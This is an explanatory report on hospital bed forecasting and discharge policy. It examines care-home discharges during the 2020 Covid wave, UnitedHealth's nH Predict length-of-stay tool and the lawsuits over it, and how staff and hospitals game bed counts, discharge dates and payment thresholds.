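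Critical care came much closer to its limit. Hospitals expanded it from 3,670 adult beds on 20 March to about 6,000 in mid-April, when Covid patients occupied just over half of them. Those roughly 3,000 patients would have filled most of the original beds and left little room for anyone with another illness.

National totals suggest that England could have avoided a shortage of general beds without the urgent discharges. The 12,600 beds available on 17 March and the minimum of 12,000 that NHS England expected to free by postponing surgery add up to 24,600, well above the peak number of Covid patients. Nobody could have known this in March, and those beds would have been enough only if they were near the patients who needed them. The National Audit Office notes that some hospitals came under great pressure, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026), which announced its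 findings on healthcare, concluded that the system "came close to collapse". That can be true of the worst-hit hospitals and of critical care even though tens of thousands of ordinary beds were empty.

### The patients who went to care homes

Between 17 March and 15 April, English hospitals discharged around 25,000 people to care homes. Hospitals prioritised testing patients with respiratory illness or flu-like symptoms. As a result, many others left untested. The National Audit Office could not establish how many of those discharged were infected.

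Helen Whately, the care minister at the time, later told the Inquiry that in late March she had heard from care homes that felt infected patients were being "sort of forced on them", according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid 19 inquiry module 6 hears about forced discharging of hospital patients*. Guidance issued on 2 April told care homes to make their full capacity available and said they could admit patients with Covid. On 15 April the government announced that everyone would be tested before admission to a care home.

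Hospitals had sent about 35,000 people to care homes in the same weeks of 2019, so the 25,000 sent in 2020 does not measure how many people the policy pushed out, though it is often taken that way. Care homes' share of all discharges rose from 2.2% to 2.8%, but this may be because hospitals had postponed much of their planned surgery, and most surgical patients go back to their own homes. The danger came from sending untested patients into shared buildings during an epidemic, and it would have existed with an ordinary number of discharges.

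### How many outbreaks began with a discharge?

About 5,900 care homes in England, or 38%, reported an outbreak between 9 March and 17 May. The 25,000 discharges would average 1.6 for each of the country's roughly 15,500 homes. Hospitals did not do the tests that would have shown how many of these patients carried the virus. For illustration, patients would have taken the virus into care homes 500 times if 2% of them carried it, and 2,500 times if 10% did.

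Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the untested discharges "an appalling error" and asked officials to find out by September 2020 which homes had received patients and how many then had outbreaks. The health department commissioned a statement from a SAGE subgroup on 10 November, according to a progress report published by the UK Parliament.

Researchers have tried two methods of estimating how many care home outbreaks began with hospital discharges. In the first, Public Health England, then the national public health agency, looked for outbreaks in which an early case was a resident who had probably caught the virus in hospital. Its 2021 report attributed 1.6% of outbreaks between January and October 2020 to such cases. That figure is probably too low for the spring because, until mid-April, officials tested at most five residents per home, and only those with symptoms. A newly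 discharged patient without symptoms could therefore start an outbreak and never appear in the data.

The other method compares homes that received a hospital patient with homes that did not, whether or not anyone tested the patient. After adjusting for the size and type of home, Public Health Scotland estimated that a discharge raised the rate of outbreaks by 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5% fall to a 54% rise. A Welsh study by Emmerson and colleagues estimated a 15% increase, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 47% rise. Neither result is statistically significant, but both intervals include increases of nearly half, which would be a serious effect. The results therefore don't show that discharges did no harm, although some commentators have read them that way.

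Larger homes had far more outbreaks in both studies. This fits the view that staff and spread in the surrounding community mattered more than discharges, since each extra member of staff might bring the virus in from outside. In a survey of English homes by the Office for National Statistics, residents had markedly higher odds of infection where managers used temporary staff on most days. SAGE's subgroup concluded in 2022 that discharges had very probably caused some outbreaks but did not appear to be the main way the virus entered care homes. That seems a fair reading, though staff could also have caught the virus from a discharged patient and carried it to another home, and neither study's method would count that second outbreak correctly.

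### What the court and the Inquiry found

About 20,000 care home residents in England died of Covid in the first wave, including the fathers of Cathy Gardner and Fay Harris, who challenged the government's policies in court. In *R (Gardner and Harris) v Secretary of State* (2022), the High Court ruled that policies issued on 17 and 19 March and 2 April 2020 were unlawful because their drafters had ignored the risk that people without symptoms could infect others. The government's chief scientific adviser had spoken of that risk on the radio on 13 March. The court found it irrational that, until mid-April, the health department did not advise homes to keep new arrivals apart from other residents for 14 days, where practicable, unless they had tested negative.

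The court dismissed the human rights claims and the claim against NHS England. It found fault with the government's advice about what should happen to patients after discharge. Under the ruling, a hospital could have acted on the same forecast and freed the same beds, provided that the government had advised care homes to isolate the new arrivals.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, defended the policy before the Inquiry in 2025. The Independent quotes him as saying nobody had yet shown him an available alternative "that would have saved more lives". His defence is stronger on the need for beds and the shortage of tests than on isolation, which needed no test but did need space and staff that some homes lacked.

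The Inquiry published its *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* on 20 October 2026. According to a summary by the mathematician Kit Yates (2026), the Inquiry accepts that hospitals needed beds but calls it a "significant omission" that England, Wales and Northern Ireland failed to advise isolation for everyone discharged to a care home. Scotland gave that advice earlier. Governments did not know which homes could isolate residents safely, although a 2016 pandemic exercise had already shown the need to plan social care capacity. According to Marsden's *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (2026), the Inquiry also found that "protecting the NHS" sometimes came at the expense of people who used and provided care. The report does not quantify the infections that hospital transfers caused, according to EconoTimes' *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Finds Isolation Gap in Care Home Transfers*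 (2026).

### New York's directive

New York's forecast was further off. On 24 March 2020, Governor Andrew Cuomo said the state, which had about 53,000 hospital beds, might need 140,000 within weeks. The number of Covid patients in hospital peaked at around 18,800 on 12 April.

The day after Cuomo's announcement, the state health department told nursing homes that they could not refuse a patient solely because of confirmed or suspected Covid, or require medically stable patients to take a test before admission. The rule stayed in force until 10 May, four weeks after the peak, when Cuomo barred hospitals from discharging anyone to a nursing home without a negative test. By then, the forecast shortage that had justified the rule had not arrived. A rule with an end date, or tied to the current number of free beds, would have lapsed sooner.

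In July 2020 the health department reported that hospitals had sent 6,326 Covid patients to nursing homes under the directive. Later records showed that the number was above 9,000. The department blamed infected staff for most of the spread and noted that about four in five of the homes that took these patients already had the virus. This weakens the case against the directive but doesn't refute it, because several infected patients can still spread the virus further in a home that already has one infected nurse.

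In 2021 the Empire Center, a think tank in Albany, compared nursing homes and associated the admissions from hospitals with several hundred extra deaths, and possibly more than 1,000. Homes that accepted more patients may have differed in other ways, so that estimate is also uncertain. The state's attorney general had found that the health department's published figures left out many residents who died after transfer to hospital, so any study that relied on those figures would have missed some deaths.

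### Judging a forecast after drastic action

Empty beds in April 2020 could mean that the models were wrong, that lockdown worked, that hospitals had moved patients out, or that patients had stayed away. More than one of these explanations can be true, and each would have had other effects that an analyst can check.

| Explanation | What else should be true | Evidence from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The model was wrong | Its forecast for the policy actually adopted also fails | New York forecasts that assumed distancing were still far too high |
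| Lockdown worked | Infections fall after it begins, and fall less without it | English hospital cases peaked about two weeks after lockdown |
| Hospitals moved patients out | Discharges rise, at least briefly | Total discharges in England fell by 45% on the year before |
| Patients stayed away | Admissions fall | Emergency admissions in England fell by 39% in April |

The last two rows follow from how admissions and discharges change occupancy. Discharges in England fell from 49,200 a day to 22,700 over the four weeks after the letter, so admissions must have fallen even further for so many beds to come free. The daily figures probably include many day patients, since 49,200 discharges a day from 100,000 beds would mean an average stay of only two days. The figures suggest that hospitals emptied largely because fewer people came in, partly through postponed operations and partly because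 emergency patients stayed at home, though they can't show exactly how many beds each measure freed.

Some of those patients probably needed care. NHS England told the National Audit Office that the fall in emergency attendances was mainly among people with minor conditions, but the auditors could not verify this. Newswav's *Covid-19 inquiry latest* reports that the Inquiry later found the slogan "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives" could have confused people who needed urgent treatment. If someone had a heart attack and stayed home, the hospital bed they needed would still be counted as empty.

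Empty beds are a poor test of an epidemic model, which predicts how many Covid patients will need a bed. Sending a patient with a broken hip home early frees a bed without changing that number. Comparing predicted with actual Covid patients therefore removes most of the effect of clearing the wards, but not all of it, because infected people who stayed in care homes, or died there, were never included in the hospital count. An analyst would have to add them using records of where people died.

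It is harder to tell whether a model was wrong or lockdown worked. Imperial's worst case assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, but people did, so the outcome can neither confirm nor refute it. It is fairer to judge the British modellers on their forecast for the policy that the government adopted, which was too optimistic about deaths. Ferguson told MPs on 25 March that, with lockdown in place, the UK might have fewer than 20,000 deaths. About that many care home residents died in England alone in the first wave. In New York, by contrast, a widely used University of Washington model was still predicting several times as many hospital patients as the state had in early April. The model already assumed social distancing, so lockdown can't explain the error.

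Analysts can also check the inputs that lockdown could not have changed. In early March, the worst case for England required 25,000 mechanical ventilators. Planners later cut this by more than a quarter, to 18,000, because some patients were recovering with less invasive treatment, not because of any change in the number of people infected.

The timing of lockdowns does not settle how much they reduced infections. In a 2020 paper in *Nature*, Flaxman and colleagues credited lockdowns with most of the fall in transmission across 11 European countries. The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections in Britain were probably falling before lockdown began on 23 March. People had already started to avoid one another, and the government had advised them to do so a week earlier. If Wood is right, the worst case did not happen partly because people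 changed their behaviour voluntarily, and some may have done so because they had heard the forecast.

Estimating what would have happened otherwise also requires a model. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on government decisions cited a modelled estimate that an earlier lockdown, on 16 March, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. In February 2026 the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry about how that report presented modelling, according to the Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page.

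## What happens when a predicted stay becomes a target?

nH Predict is software that estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States. It concerns insurance payment for nursing and rehabilitation stays, not beds on hospital wards. It is still the best-documented case of managers using a predicted stay to govern discharge, although UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. Journalists and a Senate subcommittee have obtained internal documents about its use, and a federal court has ordered the company to hand over more.

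The patients have Medicare, the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital. More than half of people eligible for Medicare have instead joined Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a fixed sum for each member and must cover the same basic services. The insurer therefore saves money when a member leaves a nursing home sooner. If it stops paying, the patient can appeal, pay the bill or leave.

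These decisions can also keep patients in hospital beds longer. In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) quote a North Carolina doctor whose stroke patient waited 10 days for an insurer to let him move to a rehabilitation hospital.

### From six million patients to one date

A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, then answers menu questions, such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software, nH Predict, finds similar patients in a database of about six million past patients. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it estimates gains in physical function, help needed after discharge, the risk of returning to hospital, the amount of therapy, the length of stay and where similar patients went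 next. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, the software took a few minutes to estimate a stay of 17 days.

An estimate like this describes a group. Suppose five similar patients stayed for 9, 11, 14, 17 and 34 days. The average stay is 17 days, but one patient needed twice as long. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told STAT that the neediest patients suffer when an insurer relies on such an average.

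The length of a past stay also depends on more than recovery. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance, and the software learns from those stays too. Hospital models have the same problem when they learn from discharges on crowded wards. naviHealth said its database includes other Medicare Advantage members but did not disclose the exact sources of its data. It could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

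### What case managers did with the prediction

A predicted date can help patients. UnitedHealth says the date gives case managers time to arrange home care and safety equipment. Several former employees told STAT that the tool was useful, and one supported it because patients generally want to go home and face a lower risk of infection there. Insurers also had waste to cut, since nursing homes had for decades kept some patients longer than necessary to collect more from Medicare.

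The prediction also influenced when naviHealth reconsidered payment. UnitedHealth says case managers use it to help set the date of the next coverage review, but that their clinical judgement comes first. At the review, they can authorise more days or refer the patient to a medical director, a physician who can refuse payment.

Former employees described a much tighter link between the projection and the discharge. According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth directed case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date projected. In a training document, it told them to mention the tentative date at their first visit and again 24 to 48 hours before a denial. In another, it suggested that if a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, they ask "Why would this patient be any different?", on the grounds that the projection already allowed for severity. naviHealth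 said the script was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

Gloria Bent said naviHealth gave her a discharge date for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, before his nursing facility had evaluated him. The company says its policy is to run the algorithm after that evaluation. naviHealth dropped the first date, 4 July 2022, but began refusing payment on 23 July. Bent won two appeals and lost the third. Her husband came home with a fever, went to hospital the next day and spent three weeks there recovering from bacterial meningitis. We can't tell from one case whether a longer stay would have prevented this, but he was clearly not well when he left.

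### The 3% and 1% targets

naviHealth also measured case managers against the predictions. Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman set a target for 2022 of keeping nursing home stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. For 2023, the target was less than 1%. It applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for 101.

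One case manager had 27 patients. If each had a predicted stay of 17 days, the total would be 459 days. The 2022 target would allow the group almost 14 extra days, and the 2023 target fewer than five. A single patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would exceed the 2023 allowance, unless other patients left early.

The 2023 target included short stays, including those that ended because the patient went back to hospital. If a patient predicted to stay 17 days was readmitted to hospital on day 5, that bad outcome would make the target easier to meet, because the case manager would have 12 spare days for other patients.

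Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. The company said the target was one of several measures and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients or judge employees on it alone. Three former case managers described much stricter enforcement. The documents show that the target existed, but the evidence on how managers enforced it comes mainly from these accounts. One presentation shows that case managers met the target early in 2023 and then exceeded it in the summer, so the target did not determine the length of every stay.

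UnitedHealth Group's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) denies in full the complaint's paragraph alleging both the 1% target and dismissals for missing it, without specifying which part is false.

### A prediction of 16.6 days

In June 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. The nH Predict algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate to support the claim that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. Her medical notes showed that she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. She had spent her life savings by the time a federal judge, more than a year later, called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer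 owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

Walter's insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. Her case shows a physician citing the prediction as a reason to end payment. But it predates the percentage targets, which came after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020, so it is not evidence of their effects. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes what appears to be her nH Predict form, which projected a stay of 16.6 days from the experience of "similar patients".

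The group's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, covered Dolores Millam, who entered a nursing home with a broken leg in August 2020. Her doctor had told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, but the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date, when staff were still moving her with a hoist. She stayed for nearly three months and ran up a bill of almost $40,000, which a judge ruled should be paid in full.

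### Why enforcement makes accuracy meaningless

If payment stops on the predicted day, recorded stays will tend to match the prediction, regardless of how long patients needed to stay. Suppose five new patients need the same lengths of stay as the five in the earlier example, and the software predicts 17 days for each.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of care needed | 9 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 34 | 6.8 days |
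| Stay if payment stops on day 17 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 17 | 3.4 days |
| Stay if staff also time every discharge for day 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

Stopping payment halves the average error only because patient E loses 17 days of care. If staff also plan every discharge for day 17, the prediction looks perfect, even though three patients stay too long and one leaves far too soon.

Retraining would make this worse. If developers replace the old stays in the database with those in the second row, the average falls to 13.6 days. Payment for the next group then stops at 13.6 days, which lowers the average again. After enough rounds, the prediction falls to nine days, the time needed by the patient who recovered fastest. Every patient then leaves on the predicted day, so retraining no longer changes the model, which is now what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. naviHealth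 has not disclosed enough about its database to show whether anything like this happened.

Actual stays match predictions less closely because some patients pay for themselves and others win appeals. Gene Lokken, whose estate is suing UnitedHealth, stayed in his nursing home for a year after the insurer stopped paying, so the nursing home's records would show a much longer stay than the insurer's record of covered days. A naviHealth supervisor told case managers that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first several months of 2023.

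A fair test needs outcomes that the payment decision does not directly determine. Researchers could check whether patients could walk and dress themselves on the predicted day, and how many later fell or returned to hospital. They could also compare these patients with similar ones whose insurers did not stop paying on that date. Executives at Optum, the UnitedHealth division that bought naviHealth, reported in 2022 that it saved more than 20% per episode of care, but savings can't replace such a test because ending necessary care also saves money.

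A hospital would have the same problem if it judged ward managers on how closely stays matched expected discharge dates, even if nobody changed the dates to meet the target.

### The alleged 90% error rate

The lawsuit's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict "has a 90% error rate". The complaint bases this figure on the claim that appeals reverse more than 90% of denials, but many people have repeated it as if nine in ten predictions were wrong. The plaintiffs make the claim about appeals "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but have not yet proved. UnitedHealth denies that claim.

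Even if accurate, a 90% reversal rate applies only to denials that someone appealed, which according to the complaint are roughly 0.2% of the total. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18, leaving 9,980 untested. The true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

The 0.2% figure is also a poor guide to these patients because it comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) in a similar lawsuit against Humana, another large insurer, uses the same figure.

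The health department's inspector general published better figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the report covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% of Appealed SNF Admission* (2026). The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

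| For every 10,000 denials | Lawsuit's figures | Inspector general's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,800 |
| Overturned | 18 | 1,710 |
| Upheld | 2 | 90 |
| Not appealed | 9,980 | 8,200 |

By these figures, insurers reversed at least 17% of all their denials, which is a serious failure rate. However, 8,200 denials were never appealed. The people who appealed may have had stronger cases, so it would be a mistake to apply the 95% reversal rate to everyone else. But some of the sickest patients may have been unable to appeal.

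naviHealth handled half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. This is good evidence of a problem with its reviews, but it doesn't measure nH Predict. The requests concerned admission rather than the end of a stay, and UnitedHealth says case managers stopped using the tool in admission reviews in May 2023, a year before these data.

Appeals against the end of a stay would be more relevant. Across Medicare Advantage, expedited appeals against ending rehabilitation services rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022. Several plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth lawsuit lost such appeals. In a letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), two senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices ending nursing stays it had issued since 2023, how many patients had appealed and how many had won. They also asked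 how soon successful patients received another notice. A former case manager had told STAT that a new denial almost always followed, so a successful appeal would gain the patient only a few days of care.

### Who makes the decision?

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not decide coverage. According to its memorandum, naviHealth has about 2,000 case managers, who can approve care but not deny it, and about 122 medical directors. Only the medical directors refuse payment on medical grounds, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

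Even if a physician medical director makes every decision, the prediction could still influence who loses coverage by helping determine which cases the director reviews and when. The director takes up a case when a case manager refers it, and the case manager uses the prediction to help choose the review date. A case manager who is already over the 1% target also has a reason to refer a borderline patient instead of approving another week.

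Physicians' independence also depends on how carefully they read the records. In 2021, naviHealth employees complained that medical directors were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor said one director "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", according to Ross and Herman. A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its reviewers to read every document.

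Dated records could help resolve this dispute. If denials clustered around the predicted day among patients whose condition had not changed, or rose when the target tightened from 3% to 1%, it would be hard to argue that the prediction had no influence. If denials followed changes in patients' condition instead, UnitedHealth's account would be much more convincing.

### The Senate investigation

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff published their report in October 2024, after reviewing more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of requests for admission to nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for the company. Its denial rate for all post-acute facilities rose from 8.7% to 22.7%. Its overall denial rate, across all kinds of care, barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so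 a regulator looking only at the total would have missed the rise in post-acute denials.

The timing suggests that naviHealth's involvement mattered, but it doesn't show that nH Predict caused the rise. UnitedHealthcare was introducing other automation in the same years, including a separate model that produced more denials in testing. The report calls the data troubling whether the decisions resulted from technology or human discretion.

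One document, a UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022, does connect nH Predict with admissions. It describes a case manager running the tool while a patient is still in hospital "to determine optimal" placement afterwards. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm made admission decisions. But the company later said that case managers had not used the tool for any part of these reviews since May 2023, the month the subcommittee opened its inquiry. This implies that they had used it before then.

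Other insurers also used predictions to save money. CVS deployed a system in April 2021 to reduce spending on nursing facilities and expected it to save about $4 million a year. Within seven months, CVS projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

The senators reported little improvement in their July 2026 letter. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of nursing facility requests in June 2024, slightly more than in 2022. It reversed 99.7% of the denials that patients appealed.

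### Medicare's rules on algorithms

Long before nH Predict, a US judge ruled in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987) that nursing home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy, and that the government can't let insurers' blanket rules replace that assessment.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, applied the same principle to software in rules that took effect in January 2024. Medicare Advantage insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. CMS told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict length of stay, but "that prediction alone" can't justify ending post-acute care. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

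What the rules prohibit depends largely on the word "alone". They clearly prohibit an automatic cut-off on day 17, but less clearly prohibit using the prediction to schedule a review for that day or rewarding staff whose patients leave by then. If a physician reassesses the patient that day and refuses further payment, the insurer appears to have followed the procedure, even if the target affected how the case reached the physician.

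To close part of this gap, the Senate report recommended that CMS expand its rules to keep predictive technology from unduly influencing human reviewers, collect denial rates for each type of care, and audit insurers whose rates rise sharply. In June 2026 the inspector general was still urging CMS to collect such data. CMS can fine insurers or stop them enrolling new members, but the fines are usually too small to matter to them, and it rarely stops enrolment. CMS's rules do not cover forecasting tools that hospitals run for themselves.

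### The lawsuits up to late 2026

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* began in a Minnesota federal court on 14 November 2023, the day STAT reported the 1% target. Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care in July 2022, after about two and a half weeks of physical therapy. According to the complaint, his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. The complaint gives no predicted length of stay for him, so it doesn't establish that nH Predict affected his case.

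In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern the company's promise, in its contracts with members, that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court will therefore consider whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not whether nH Predict was accurate or patients needed longer stays.

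The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (9 March 2026) settled a dispute over which documents UnitedHealth must disclose. The company must produce records of how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also produce records of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, its internal AI board's reviews of the tool, and how staff who make recommendations on post-acute care are evaluated, paid and disciplined. For 300 patients, it must identify the medical directors and case managers involved in deciding to end coverage.

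UnitedHealth does not have to disclose nH Predict's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, so the plaintiffs will find it hard to test its predictions. The staff records may be more useful to them, because the records could show whether managers rewarded employees for matching the prediction. The order leaves open whether UnitedHealth used the tool to make coverage decisions.

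In May 2026 the *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to produce these documents. The plaintiffs did not oppose the extension. Later that month, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected members. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier.

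## How do staff game bed numbers, discharge dates and thresholds?

Gaming means changing records or behaviour to improve a number or gain a resource without serving the purpose behind it. Hospitals have gamed waiting-time targets and payment rules, and some doctors and consultants accuse ward nurses of hiding empty beds. There is little direct evidence that staff game machine-learning forecasts. The evaluations at Hartford, Virtua and Bradford did not test for it, and the closest documented case is nH Predict, where managers measured staff against the software's projections. Most claims about gaming forecasts are therefore inferences from older targets and payment rules.

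People use "gaming" for several kinds of behaviour that damage a forecast in different ways. Some corrupt the inputs, which are the data a model predicts from, while others corrupt the labels, which are the recorded outcomes it learns from.

| Behaviour | Example | Who gains | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or late records | A nurse enters a discharge two hours late | Ward staff, who get a pause before the next patient | Occupancy looks too high and the departure time is wrong |
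| Real changes in care to hit a number | A hospital keeps a patient until a payment rises | The hospital, and managers with bonuses | The departure time is right, but the model learns the payment rule |
| Workarounds that protect a patient | A nurse overstates a patient's needs to get enough time for care | The patient, perhaps at other patients' expense | The patient looks sicker than she is |

### Hidden beds

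Nurses who promptly report an empty bed soon have a new patient to assess, so delaying the report gives them time to catch up on other work. Even an empty bed takes up nursing time, according to *Nursing resource implications of the unoccupied bed*, a study from a Brisbane hospital by Veach, Anderson and colleagues.

Relias Media's *How ED managers can find those elusive beds* gives two accounts of staff hiding beds in American hospitals. Marty Karpiel, a consultant, recommends tracking software partly because it bypasses "the nurse who may have an incentive to hide the bed". The staff who collect a departing patient report the vacancy by phone, and the system pages a cleaner. Ray Ricci, an emergency physician in California, says that "somehow, beds become available" when his hospital has none left and is about to turn ambulances away. A supervisor compares the admissions office's list of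 open beds with what the charge nurses report, and finds four beds.

These are anecdotes from people who want beds for emergency patients. The search may also prompt ward staff to finish cleaning or send someone home, which would free a bed that nobody had been hiding.

Research on nurses' work suggests that staff who seem to be hiding beds may have more innocent reasons. *Inside 'bed management'* (Allen, 2015), an observational study of nurses in a UK hospital, describes bed management as "match-making", in which nurses fit patients to beds through everyday adjustments, mostly without explicit criteria. A nurse who keeps quiet about a bed while waiting for a suitable patient could be doing this kind of matching. In *Exploration of clinicians' decision-making regarding transfer of patient care*, a bed manager complains about empty beds on an assessment unit while patients wait in the emergency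 department. But a nurse who coordinated shifts on the unit describes calling for those patients and waiting for them to arrive. Some of the beds were empty only "on paper", because the previous patient had not yet left.

Ordinary delays also keep beds out of use. Jones and Parsons surveyed nurses about 40 discharges and found that delays averaged 225 minutes, with paperwork and transport the most common causes. Nurses are unlikely to admit concealment in a survey, but these causes are common enough to explain many late discharges without it.

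Delays in refilling beds can use up a lot of capacity, whatever causes them. Relias Media's *To smooth discharge, check bed 'life cycle'* lists the steps between a discharge order and the next patient's arrival, including reporting the order, moving the patient out, cleaning the bed and handing over. In a full 500-bed hospital with an average stay of five days, 100 patients leave each day. If each bed stays out of use for three hours longer than necessary, the hospital loses the equivalent of 12 or 13 beds on an average day.

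Hidden beds also make the morning forecast overstate the shortage. In the earlier example, planners calculated a shortage of 9 beds. If four wards were each hiding one empty bed, the real shortage would be 5. Managers might postpone four operations unnecessarily, and the wards that reported honestly would receive the next patients.

Late entries affect a model's labels too. Suppose nurses on busy wards usually record afternoon discharges after the evening handover. A model trained on these records will predict that many patients leave in the evening. Planners may find this prediction useful because it matches when beds will appear on their screens. But if the hospital then installs tracking software that removes the delay, the model will predict those beds several hours too late.

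### Expected discharge dates

Some expected discharge dates are defaults that involve no judgement about the patient, like Virtua Health's old assumption that everyone would stay three days. Using a default isn't dishonest, but an analyst could later mistake it for a clinician's estimate. At one Hartford hospital, clinicians' dates were a poor guide to when patients would leave, which might be because staff entered them carelessly or because recovery is hard to predict.

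Staff can also change a discharge date after it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a ward expects a patient to leave on Tuesday. On Tuesday the staff change the date to Wednesday, on Wednesday they change it to Friday, and on Friday the patient leaves. If the hospital keeps only the latest date, the ward appears to have predicted the discharge perfectly, even though its original date was three days too early.

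Staff should update a patient's expected discharge date when the patient gets worse, so a changed date is not in itself evidence of gaming. But staff have an incentive to misuse updates when managers judge a ward by how often patients leave on the expected date. A hospital that records every version of the date, and when each change was made, can at least distinguish a forecast made well before discharge from one made as the patient was leaving.

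### The "magic day" in long-term care hospitals

The clearest evidence that a threshold can change when hospitals discharge patients comes from American long-term care hospitals, which treat people who need hospital care for weeks, such as patients on ventilators. From October 2002, Medicare phased in a system that paid these hospitals much less for stays below a threshold, which varied by diagnosis. Once a stay passed the threshold, the hospital received a large lump sum.

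Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018), in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs*, analysed stays from 2007 to 2012. On average, payments rose by $1,380 a day up to the threshold, jumped by $13,625 when the patient reached it, and then stopped rising. These figures imply that a hospital received about $24,800 for a typical patient who left the day before the threshold and about $38,400 for one who left a day later.

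The share of stays ending each day rose from about 2% to 9% on the threshold day and stayed high for another 7 to 10 days. *Strategic Patient Discharge* (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in records from 2004 to 2013. In the three days after the threshold, 25.7% of patients left, compared with 6.8% in the three days before it.

Eliason and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that the spike in discharges at the threshold simply reflects how long patients take to recover, even though Medicare based the threshold on the typical stay for each diagnosis. The spike moved with the threshold across diagnoses and from one year to the next. There was no spike in 2002, before the new payments began. Discharges to patients' own homes, which are the easiest to time, followed the payments most closely, while deaths did not follow them.

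People in the industry called the threshold the "magic day". Eliason and colleagues quote a Wall Street Journal investigation that describes staff bringing printouts of each patient's date to meetings about treatment. Managers' bonuses depended partly on how many patients left near that date. For-profit hospitals responded to the threshold more strongly than non-profit ones, and hospitals bought by the two dominant chains became more likely to time discharges around it. African American patients were particularly susceptible to these timed discharges.

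The hospitals gained at Medicare's expense. Eliason and colleagues estimate that the average hospital kept patients about a week longer than it would have if payment had not depended on length of stay. Removing the incentive would have saved Medicare more than $500 million a year on the nine most common diagnoses alone.

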